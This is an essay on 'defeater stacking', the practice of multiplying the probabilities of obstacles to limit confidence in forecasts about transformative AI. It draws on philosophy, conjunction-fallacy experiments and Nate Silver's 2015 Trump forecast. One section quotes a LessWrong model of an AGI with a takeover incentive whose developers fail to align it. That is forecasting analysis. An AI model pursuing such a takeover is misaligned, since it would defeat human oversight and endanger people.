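# Defeater stacking and the limits of confident forecasts about transformative AI

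## What defeaters are and how they limit a forecast

A forecast about advanced AI usually depends on several conditions, and the failure of any one can be enough to make it wrong. A recent example is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027". It forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the best human team in the world without AI.

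Many things could prevent that. Governments or companies could deliberately hold back development. A war could cut off the supply of chips. The recent speed-up in AI research could fade. AI systems could master most of a researcher's work but stay weak at the rest, such as judging which experiments are worth running.

A defeater is a condition that, if it held, would stop a forecast event from happening or make an argument for it fail. Defeater stacking means listing several defeaters and combining their probabilities to limit how confident a forecast may be. The term is not established in philosophy or forecasting, but the practice is familiar. A sceptic lists six or ten things that must all go right, assigns each a probability, multiplies them, and arrives at a small number. This sometimes exposes real overconfidence, but the same procedure can make almost anything look improbable, including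 things that later happen.

A deliberate slowdown is a realistic defeater. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. Amodei also called for an industry-wide slowdown, but wrote that a full stop or pause would be infeasible and undesirable. The effect on a forecast depends on the length of the delay. One of the simpler extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues points to July or September 2027, and a six-week shift would keep either date in 2027, but six months would push it into 2028. Their forecast also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so a slowdown would count only against people who repeat the number without that assumption.

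### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

The idea of a defeater comes from philosophy and law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed in 1949 that special circumstances can defeat the claim that a contract exists even where the standard definition of a contract fits. The philosopher John Pollock turned this idea into a general theory. His *Justification and Defeat* (1994) starts with a reason that creates a presumption in favour of a conclusion without proving it. Further information can defeat that presumption in two ways. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion, while an undercutting defeater attacks the link between the reason and the conclusion. In Pollock's example of an undercutting defeater, an object looks red, but red lamps are shining on it. Because red lamps can make things look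 red when they are not, the object's appearance no longer supports the belief that it is red, though the lamps give no reason to think it is some other colour.

A long deliberate slowdown would be a rebutting defeater for the 2027 forecast, and a stronger one than Pollock's definition requires, because it would prevent the event rather than just count against it. The forecast also has undercutting defeaters. The largest piece of evidence behind it is a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. If that guess is badly wrong, the argument loses its main support, but this would not show that superhuman AI researchers will not arrive in 2027. Lifland and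 colleagues raise two other undercutting doubts themselves, that their modelling may contain errors and that staff may overstate how much AI speeds up their work.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% probability if the evidence for it is sound and 25% if it is not, and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is unsound. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 49.5%. Someone who assumed the event could not happen if the evidence was unsound would count only the first term and get 42%. This error is modest with one undercutting defeater but can be large with six or seven, because each multiplication leaves out the cases in which the evidence was unsound and the event happened anyway.

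No list of defeaters is ever complete. Forecasters assume that nothing outside the situation they modelled will intrude, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "closed world", but unforeseen interventions can upset any prediction. They can also make progress faster than predicted. Less than three months before the November forecast, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026 was less than 4% under even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based distributions. The group now interprets METR's report as implying a factor of 1.7.

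### The chain rule and independence

A conjunctive forecast comes true only if every one of several conditions holds. The chain rule gives its probability. For three conditions:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each factor after the first is a conditional probability. To estimate it, the forecaster supposes that the earlier conditions have held, considers what the world would then look like, and judges how likely the next condition is in that world. Each condition estimated this way is called a stage. The rule holds for any events, in any order, however they are related.

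*AI doom is not only disjunctive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives example probabilities for four requirements that must all be met for the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) to directly cause a catastrophe. The system must pursue goals in a way that gives it an incentive to take over if those goals are wrong (35%). Its developers must fail to align it (25%). It must get access to real-world resources (75%). It must also be powerful enough to succeed (80%). Each probability assumes that the earlier requirements have been met, so the overall probability is their product, 5.25%. Much more pessimistic inputs of 65%, 85%, 85% and 95% still give about 45%.

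Independence is an extra assumption that simplifies the rule. Two conditions are independent if learning that one holds does not change the probability of the other, so that P(B given A) equals P(B). With more than two conditions, the probability of each must also stay the same whatever combination of the others holds. Only then can a forecaster estimate the probability of each condition separately and multiply the results. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 50%. If they are independent, the probability that both hold is 25%. If B is 90% likely when A holds, the probability that both hold is 45%.

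### Ten defeaters of 10% each

If a forecast comes true exactly when none of ten defeaters holds, and each defeater has a probability of 10%, the forecast's probability can be anywhere from 0% to 90%, depending on how much the defeaters overlap.

If ten defeaters each rule out ten of a hundred equally likely futures, the number left depends on how much the defeaters overlap. Ninety futures remain if they all rule out the same ten, and none remain if each rules out a different ten. If the defeaters are independent, each removes a tenth of what the earlier ones left, leaving 90, then 81, then about 73, and about 35 after all ten.

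| How the ten defeaters overlap | At least one holds | None holds: the forecast comes true |
|---|---|---|
| All ten always occur together | 10% | 90% |
| Five independent pairs, each pair occurring together | 41% | 59% |
| All ten are independent | 65% | 35% |
| No two ever occur together | 100% | 0% |

The individual estimates are identical in every row, so only the dependence between the defeaters separates 90% from zero. In general the probability of two things together is not a function of their separate probabilities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) notes. What the separate probabilities do supply is a pair of bounds. Write d₁ to dₙ for the probabilities of the defeaters. Then:

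max(0, 1 − (d₁ + … + dₙ)) ≤ P(no defeater holds) ≤ 1 − (the largest of d₁ to dₙ)

The right-hand side follows because a future without any defeater is also a future without the most likely one. The left-hand side is the worst case, in which no two defeaters occur together, so their probabilities add up. In 1966, Patrick Suppes proved the corresponding theorem for valid arguments, that the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises.

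An ordinary lottery is an exact example of the worst case. In the version that Pollock discusses, a million tickets are on sale and exactly one will win, so any given ticket has a 99.9999% chance of losing. Multiplying those million probabilities as though they were independent gives about a 37% chance that every ticket loses, when the true probability is zero.

When doubts are small, the range of possible overall confidence is much narrower. Safety engineers also use the term "defeaters" for doubts about a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of such an argument, about whether an AI system would add to the risk of cyberattacks. The fragment has seven components, all of them required. For 95% confidence overall, each component needs 99.3%,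 whether one multiplies the seven probabilities or adds the seven doubts of 0.7%. Overall confidence can then range only from 95.1% to 99.3%, so dependence between the doubts hardly matters. With ten doubts of 10%, the range is 0% to 90%, and dependence almost entirely determines the result. Long-range forecasts about AI tend to resemble the case with ten larger doubts. Barrett and colleagues expect that confidence as high as 99.3% would be very hard to reach when it rests on judgements about uncertain future outcomes.

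The upper bound in defeater stacking holds however the defeaters are correlated. It equals the probability of the most doubtful required condition, so someone who gives a 10% chance to a condition that would prevent an event can't consistently give the event 95%. Unlisted defeaters don't weaken this bound, since they could only lower the probability, but they do undermine the lower bound, which assumes a complete list. Adding nine more defeaters of 10% each leaves the upper bound at 90%. To get from 90% to 35%, a sceptic has to argue that the defeaters are roughly independent, and the length of the list doesn't support that claim. Someone who defends 90% also needs an argument, because that figure requires all ten defeaters to coincide.

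Some defeaters tend to occur together, while others tend to exclude each other. A serious accident with an AI system could lead to both a voluntary pause and a restrictive law. The accident would then be a common cause, a single fact that makes several defeaters more likely, or less likely, together (reactor engineers have built explicit models of such causes). For the same individual probabilities, this overlap makes it more likely that neither defeater occurs than if they were independent. But if AI progress stalls for technical reasons, governments have less reason to restrain it. A stall and a government slowdown therefore overlap less than independence implies, so the chance of avoiding both is lower than the product of the chances of avoiding each.

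### Conjunctive and disjunctive forecasts

A disjunctive forecast comes true if any one of several conditions holds. It is at least as probable as its most likely condition, whereas a conjunctive forecast, which needs all its conditions to hold, is at most as probable as its least likely one. Writers on AI risk have used both forms to forecast existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who in 2021 modelled existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI as requiring six conditions, with the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who in 2022 treated it as the result of any of several. Sotala, in a book chapter on catastrophic AI risk, likewise describes many routes, any one of which could lead to disaster.

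An outcome that requires several conditions fails to happen if any one of them fails, so a forecast can always be written as either a conjunction or a disjunction. The choice of which outcome to break into parts can therefore decide which one looks unlikely. If catastrophe needs ten independent conditions, each 90% likely, its probability is 35%. If survival needs ten such conditions instead, survival has a probability of 35% and catastrophe 65%. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but they assume different requirements and probabilities, and calling an outcome "conjunctive" doesn't show which assumptions are right. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* points out that a conjunctive outcome can still be likely, since ten conditions at 99% each give a probability of about 90%.

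The same post combines the two forms. The risk from a single project is conjunctive, at 5.25% for the first one. But the world will probably see many such projects, and a catastrophe from any of them is enough, so the risk across projects is disjunctive. The post puts this total at about 25%. Five independent projects at 5.25% each would already give 24%, but the post does not use this calculation, because the outcomes are highly correlated and the risk per project should fall as developers get better at alignment and monitoring.

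Mixed structures also affect which doubts belong in the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with four premises, where the conclusion needs the first premise and either the second or the third, but not the fourth. The doubts about the premises are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11. Adding all four gives an upper limit of 9/11 on the doubt about the conclusion. Leaving out the fourth premise lowers the limit to 5/11, and counting the second and third at half weight, because either is enough, lowers it to 3/11. A forecaster who treated all four premises as requirements and added their doubts would therefore get a limit three times too high.

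People can make two opposite errors with such lists. In the conjunction fallacy, they judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, so added details make a story seem more likely when they should make it seem less likely. In the multiple-stage fallacy, a forecaster multiplies probability estimates for many stages and gets a result that is too low, because the estimates are too moderate or not properly conditioned on the earlier stages, or because some stages aren't required.

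## Experiments on conjunctions and lists of possible failures

Psychologists have studied the conjunction fallacy since the 1970s. They have also found that naming the ways something could fail makes failure seem more likely, which works against confident forecasts.

### Linda and the Istanbul forecasters

The best-known experiment on conjunctions concerns a fictional woman called Linda. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described her as a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate of 31 who had cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second option, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The researchers argued that people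 judged how well each statement matched the description, and that adding feminism improves the match. When the researchers described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the statements correctly.

Training in statistics helped only when the comparison was easy to see. When the two statements were in a list of eight, 85% of doctoral students in decision science made the error, compared with 89% of undergraduates who had never studied statistics. When participants rated only those two statements, 36% of graduate students with several statistics courses made it, compared with 82% of undergraduates.

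Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group judged the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, so the forecast that required both got more than three times the probability. The forecasters made a smaller error of the same kind about oil, giving a probability of 0.22% to a 30% fall in American consumption and 0.36% to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices.

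Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody in Istanbul contradicted themselves. Those who judged the suspension alone may not have thought of an invasion of Poland, in which case 0.14% was too low. If the other group was persuaded because the invasion made a good story, 0.47% was too high. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because nobody knows the true probability. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the result as a warning about futurists who keep adding details to their predictions. The warning is fair for detailed scenarios of how AI will develop, but such scenarios can also remind readers of real possibilities.

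### Bets that need several successes

People overestimate the probability of conjunctions even when no story misleads them. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single chance event and a gamble on a series of them. Their choices implied that they judged the compound event by the probability of its components. They therefore overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

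Seven independent draws that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed only 48% of the time, so a single draw with a 50% chance of success is a slightly better bet. Someone whose estimate stays too close to 90% will prefer the seven draws. The same person, told that seven independent things each have a 10% chance of going wrong, will stay too close to 10% and underestimate the 52% chance that at least one does. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed when each step is likely to work but the plan can fail in many unlikely ways.

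This is the best laboratory evidence in favour of defeater stacking. A forecaster who has never written the stages down will probably overestimate the chance that all of them occur. Multiplying the stages' probabilities corrects that only if the individual estimates are sound.

### Frequencies and the meaning of "and"

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that such errors shrink or disappear when people reason about frequencies instead of the probability of a single event. He and Ralph Hertwig asked people how many of 200 women who fit Linda's description were bank tellers, and how many were bank tellers and active feminists. When the same person answered both questions, the conjunction effect disappeared. Hertwig and Gigerenzer also objected that "probable" has several everyday meanings, so a person can interpret the question sensibly and still appear to break a mathematical rule.

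Tversky and Kahneman had already found much the same effect of using frequencies. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of the students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second question. When the questions asked for numbers out of 100 men instead, the share who did so fell to 25%, and to 11% among those who first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

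The ambiguity of "probable" is a weaker explanation for the result of another of their experiments, because the instructions never used the word "probability". Students could win $25 if a sequence of colours they chose turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, which can't appear unless the shorter one does. Among the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence.

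Hertwig then questioned how people interpret the word "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues" goes to everyone in either group, so "bank tellers and active feminists" might mean all the bank tellers plus all the feminists. In Munich he asked separate groups of 30 students about 1,000 women like Linda. On average, they estimated that 132 were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 were "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

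Kahneman disagreed, and he and Hertwig ran joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports three of them. Some participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers. Others estimated how many were both bank tellers and feminists, with the two descriptions joined by "and" or by the less ambiguous "and are". The experiments differed in how many unrelated categories, such as high school teachers, each participant also judged.

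| Unrelated categories | Bank tellers | Joined by "and" | Joined by "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Five, ranked before estimating | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

With one or five unrelated categories listed, both wordings produced a conjunction effect, so neither frequencies nor clearer wording removed it. Without unrelated categories, the effect appeared only with the ambiguous "and", as Hertwig had predicted. Neither he nor Kahneman had expected the overall pattern. Kahneman thought that comparing categories led people to match Linda against a typical member, while a single question made them think more carefully. Hertwig pointed out that the five extra categories had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but barely changed the combined estimate. With the clearer wording, an experimenter could therefore produce or remove the effect by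 adding or omitting unrelated categories.

A second character, James, produced no conjunction effect in the experiment with one unrelated category. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the study with 1,032 people. According to FORRT's replication register entry, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, they found the effect for Linda but not for James, and no support for the idea that an ambiguous "and" explains it. The conjunction fallacy is real, but its strength depends heavily on the material.

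Forecasters can get some of the benefit of frequencies by asking in how many of 100 possible futures every stage holds. This is likely to help less than it did in the health survey, because nobody can count futures the way they can count men with heart attacks.

### What people miss when a list is incomplete

A fault tree starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, showed mechanics a tree for a car that will not start. It had seven main branches, including ignition faults, fuel faults, vandalism and "all other problems", and the mechanics estimated how many of 100 breakdowns belonged to each. A second group saw the tree without three of the branches. This group should have moved all the breakdowns from the missing branches to "all other problems", but the researchers found that people were quite insensitive to what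 the tree left out. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, likewise report that only some of the probability moved to the "all other" branch.

People who read a short list of obstacles to an AI forecast are like the second group. They give too little weight to the obstacles left off the list, so they are more confident in the forecast than they should be. A longer list can correct this.

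But Fischhoff and his colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches. A sceptic who replaces "regulation" with "American regulation" and "European regulation" may raise the total doubt without offering a new reason. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, measured how much a longer list of diagnoses can change doctors' probability estimates. They described a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same options plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

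The doctors with the short list gave 50% to "none of the above". Those with the long list, which named three of these alternatives, gave 69% to the same set of possibilities. The average probability of gastroenteritis, one of the leading diagnoses, was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long list, although the patient was the same.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built a general account of such results. On this account people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. The judged probability of a hypothesis H rather than an alternative A is:

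P(H rather than A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Here s stands for support, the strength of the evidence for a description that a person has in mind when judging it. The central assumption is that splitting a description into specific parts usually raises its total support. The parts remind people of possibilities they had forgotten and make the ones they remembered more prominent.

Suppose "the forecast comes true" and "the forecast fails" each have a support of 4, so the forecast gets a probability of 50%. If a sceptic replaces "the forecast fails" with four specific defeaters, each with a support of 2, support for failure rises to 8 and the forecast's probability drops to 4/12, or 33%. A believer can likewise raise the probability by listing four ways the forecast could come true.

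Redelmeier and colleagues also tested 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv, who read about a 67-year-old man in hospital after a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes: that he would die during this stay, leave hospital but die within a year, live between one and ten years, or live longer than that. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%. Exactly one of the outcomes must happen, so the estimates should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. The average estimate for each outcome was also higher than its published frequency.

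That check is missing when a sceptic stacks defeaters. Two defeaters can both hold, so their probabilities can correctly add up to more than 100%, and a high total wouldn't reveal the same inflation. If someone inflates ten independent defeaters of 10% by the physicians' average factor of 1.64, to 16.4% each, the forecast falls from 35% to about 17%. The size of the inflation among AI forecasters is unknown, but the calculation shows why a long list of individually reasonable probabilities needs an outside check.

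One such check is to ask a single question about the whole event. The researchers asked half of a group of 149 medical students for the probability that the patient would survive his hospital stay, and the other half for the probability that he would die. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. Support theory predicts a total of 100% for any pair of opposites, but *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports some experiments in which the two answers added up to more than 100% and others in which they added up to less.

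A shorter list isn't necessarily more accurate, since a longer one can remind a doctor of a diagnosis they had forgotten, such as appendicitis. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, instead of weighing one specific diagnosis against an unspecified remainder. A forecaster breaks that rule by comparing ten named defeaters with a bare "it happens", or a detailed scenario with a bare "it doesn't". Listing more possibilities can also change decisions. In a case of fever and headache, 20% of medical students recommended a brain scan when the text named sinusitis as one possible diagnosis, compared with 32% when it also named four others.

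### When decomposition improves accuracy

A list might distort individual judgements and still be worth making, if the combined answer came out closer to the truth. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested this with quantities that they could look up. They assigned 280 people at random either to estimate a number directly or to estimate several parts that multiply to give it. There were ten numbers, and the researchers expected decomposition to help with the very large and uncertain ones. They measured error as the factor by which an estimate missed, so that 2 means twice or half the right answer. These are five of their results:

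| Quantity | Correct answer | Error, direct | Error, from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents a year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| US presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |

Decomposition improved five of the six estimates of very large numbers and worsened three of the other four. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large numbers as roughly 20-fold, but they get this by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing one by the other gives a median improvement by a factor of about four.

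Decomposition should help when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole and the errors in the parts are not all in the same direction. The wheat problem met both conditions. In the Argentine immigration problem, people disagreed as much about each part as about the total, and multiplying the parts compounded their mistakes. The researchers had expected people to know one of the parts, the population of the United States, but the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of two.

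Forecasts about AI often fail to meet the same conditions. The chance that developers who have built a very capable system will solve alignment is hardly easier to judge than the chance of catastrophe. A forecaster's general outlook also affects their estimate at every stage. MacGregor and Armstrong note that if two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. If six stages are each 20% too low, the product is about a quarter of what it should be. Underestimating every stage in this way is one form of the multiple-stage fallacy, and the best-known example of the fallacy is Nate Silver's 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chances.

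Breaking an estimate into parts did little to correct overconfidence. People who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to fall within 10% of the true value, but only 11% did. Those who used parts expected 33%, and 9% did.

Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum later tested decomposition on statistical forecasts instead of individual guesses. In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, they split time series such as airline revenues and highway safety records into parts driven by different forces, and forecast the parts separately. The typical error fell by more than half for nine series that wholly or partly met their conditions for decomposition, but hardly changed for three that did not. This agrees with the earlier result that decomposition helps under particular conditions, but both studies tested estimates of quantities. A probability built from six conditional judgements is a different kind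 of estimate, and its correct value can't be looked up afterwards.

### From short tasks to forecasts decades ahead

Some of these errors are wrong however far ahead the forecast looks. An invasion followed by a diplomatic break can't be more probable than the break, whether the date is next year or 2060, and the probabilities of four mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to 164%. Looking for such contradictions is useful in long-range forecasts because we can find them without waiting for the outcome.

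These experiments may not show how large the errors are in AI forecasts. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke the conjunction fallacy, and they warn that the results are not an unbiased estimate of how common it is. Their Istanbul question concerned events less than 18 months away. Most participants in these studies answered brief questions about subjects they had not chosen, whereas people who publish AI forecasts may work on them for months and face critics who go through every stage. Such work and criticism should remove the most obvious mistakes. When the researchers showed a group of doctors their own conjunction errors, most were surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

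Scrutiny is less likely to remove the effects of description, because a published forecast usually gives only one list of stages or defeaters, and readers don't find out what they would have thought with a different list. The biases can also shift a forecast in opposite directions. People overestimate the probability of a long chain of likely steps when they judge it as a whole, but they can also overestimate the probability of each obstacle when they judge them one at a time. None of these experiments measured which bias is stronger in a forecast that has both.

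Researchers could test how the description of an AI outcome affects forecasts without waiting decades to see whether it happens. They could ask three groups of forecasters how likely the same outcome is, giving the first only the outcome, the second a list of ways it could come true, and the third a list of defeaters. Any large gap between the groups' average answers would come from the description. It would show how much a confident forecast depends on who wrote the list, but not which group was closest to the truth.

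## Nate Silver's six stages for Donald Trump in 2015

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver was famous for his accurate state-by-state forecasts of the 2012 election. Trump was already leading the polls, but Silver's article, "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom", split the contest into six stages and gave him at best a 50% chance of surviving each. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online reference work, lists the stages:

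| Stage | What Trump had to do |
|---|---|
| Free-for-all | Hold attention in a crowded field |
| Heightened scrutiny | Keep his support once voters looked at him more closely |
| Iowa and New Hampshire | Do well in the first two contests |
| Winnowing | Stay competitive as rivals dropped out |
| Delegate accumulation | Win enough delegates, despite weak organisation |
| Endgame | Survive any attempt by party leaders to stop him at the convention |

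Six factors of 50% multiply to 1.56%, or roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

In *How Trump conquered the Republican Party* (June 2026), Silver called this the biggest mistake of his career. He had relied partly on the 2012 race, in which insurgents such as Herman Cain and Rick Santorum surged in the polls but lost to the establishment's candidate, Mitt Romney. He had also relied on academic research, notably the book *The Party Decides*, which suggested that party elites usually get the nominee they want. If Republican voters had stopped caring what those elites wanted, that one change would make the scrutiny, the winnowing and the convention all easier for Trump to survive.

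### The three errors in the multiple-stage fallacy

In March 2016, during the primaries, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used the forecast to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. Trump had by then passed the first four stages. Silver had given the remaining two 50% each, which implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets gave 74%. Yudkowsky allowed that a low estimate in August might have been reasonable, but he objected to the chance Silver's figures implied once Trump had survived four stages.

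The first error is to estimate later stages without properly assuming that the earlier ones went well. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the next spring, instead of a Trump who had already beaten most of his rivals. In *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016) went further and said that Silver had treated the stages as independent. The figures alone can't prove this, because six properly conditional probabilities could all be 50%, and multiplying them would then be correct. The question is whether 50% was reasonable at each stage for someone who had passed all the earlier ones.

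Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that Trump's support is durable, in which case he passes each stage with a probability of 90%. Otherwise it is fragile, and he passes each with a probability of 40%. Considered on its own, every stage has a probability of 45%, and multiplying six of those gives 0.8%. But each success makes it more likely that the support is durable, so the conditional probabilities rise:

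| Stage | Chance that support is durable, given earlier successes | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 36% | 58% |
| 4 | 56% | 68% |
| 5 | 74% | 77% |
| 6 | 86% | 83% |

The conditional probabilities multiply to 5.7%, about seven times the first answer. After Trump passes four stages, his chance of the nomination is 64%, whereas a 45% chance at each of the two remaining stages would give only 20%. A forecaster could therefore have given Trump about 6% in August and still come fairly close to the market in March.

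Even people who know the rule may revise too little when they only imagine the earlier successes. Yudkowsky tentatively suggested that they don't realise how much such a surprise would change their view. A forecaster asked to suppose that Trump has passed four stages can treat this as four strokes of luck and leave the 10% unchanged. Someone who watches it happen sees the vote counts and rivals dropping out and needs an explanation for them, whereas someone imagining it has to come up with both the evidence and the explanation.

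The second error is to ignore alternative routes. Multiplying the stages' probabilities gives the right answer only if every stage is required, and the Bar-Yams objected that a campaign can survive losing one. Trump, for example, lost Iowa to Ted Cruz and still became the nominee. Yudkowsky did not think this error had mattered much in Silver's forecast. Arbital's later account notes that Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so the sixth stage never really happened. That could equally be an example of the first error, because a candidate with a majority of the delegates is very likely to survive the convention.

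The third error comes from people's reluctance to give extreme probabilities. If they give every stage a middling figure, adding stages pushes the product towards zero, and someone who wants a low answer will be tempted to add more. Peter Bruce, in Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, noted that Silver's choice of six stages was arbitrary. At 50% each, four stages would have given Trump a 6% chance, and eight would have given him 0.4%. Matching the market in March required probabilities of something like 90% and 80% for the last two stages. Yudkowsky remarked that these would have sounded overconfident without a market price to support them.

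More extreme estimates are not necessarily better. In autumn 2015 an anonymous poster in an online discussion, *Can Donald Trump Actually Win The White House?*, called Silver's 50-50 chances oversimplified and gave new estimates for the stages. The poster gave Trump 100% for surviving scrutiny, 50% for Iowa and New Hampshire, 70% for the winnowing and 0% for accumulating delegates. Because the stages are multiplied together, the 0% made Trump's overall chance zero regardless of the other estimates.

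The Bar-Yams also found a problem with the forecast that was visible before anyone voted. Seventeen candidates were running, and all faced similar obstacles. If each had the 1.56% chance Silver gave Trump, their chances would add up to only 27%, although one of them was almost certain to win. An equal share would have been about 6% each, or a 62% chance of surviving each stage instead of 50%. Silver therefore needed a strong reason to give the leader in the polls about a quarter of an average candidate's chance, though Trump's chance could still have been below 6% if his rivals' chances were higher.

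### Silver's own explanation

Silver raised his estimate of Trump's chances slowly. In a CNN interview transcribed in Grabien's *Nate Silver*, he gave Trump and Ben Carson about a 5% chance each. By January 2016, according to Morris (2016), he had Trump at 12–13%. In May, with the nomination all but settled, he wrote "We didn't just get unlucky" in a post-mortem quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*.

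Silver's main admission was that his early forecasts were educated guesses, not the output of a statistical model. He argued that the historical record made Trump an underdog but was too short to justify such a low probability, because the modern nomination process began only in 1972. He thought the result might favour forecasts based on polls alone over those that add "fundamentals". He also warned that one event is a poor test of a probability, and that people might overrate the next candidate who resembled Trump.

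Silver had overcorrected in this way. Four years earlier he had criticised experts for dismissing Herman Cain, writing that they underestimate how likely they are to be wrong. Cain dropped out a month later, and Silver said he had "over-learned" the lesson by the time Trump appeared. The Bar-Yams complained that Silver blamed political factors and the difficulty of the problem but never explained what was wrong with multiplying six 50% probabilities.

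The post-mortem also gave a revised estimate of roughly 10–12%. Silver had found six or eight comparable past candidates, depending on how he counted, and all had lost. A standard correction for small samples adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, which gives 1 in 8 or 1 in 10. In the six-stage version, a 12% overall chance corresponds to about a 70% chance of passing each stage.

Sam Wang, who ran a rival forecasting site at Princeton, wrote in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016) that the new figure was high enough to reduce embarrassment and low enough to stay credible. He doubted that Silver would have revised his estimate if Trump had lost. One of Wang's readers pointed out that the same method could have started from a candidate's share of the field, about 1 in 16. This would add one imaginary win and fifteen imaginary losses and give only 4–5%. The revised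 estimate therefore depends heavily on a starting point that can't be determined from the historical record.

Wang (2016) had suggested a simpler cause two weeks earlier in *Did data journalism lose*, arguing that FiveThirtyEight's writers resisted the evidence in Trump's favour because they disliked him. If so, better conditioning would not have been enough, because the same dislike could have lowered the conditional estimates too.

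### Kaufman's defence of multiplying stages

In the same post, Yudkowsky also criticized the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed about 30 things that could go wrong, and Yudkowsky called the result an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy.

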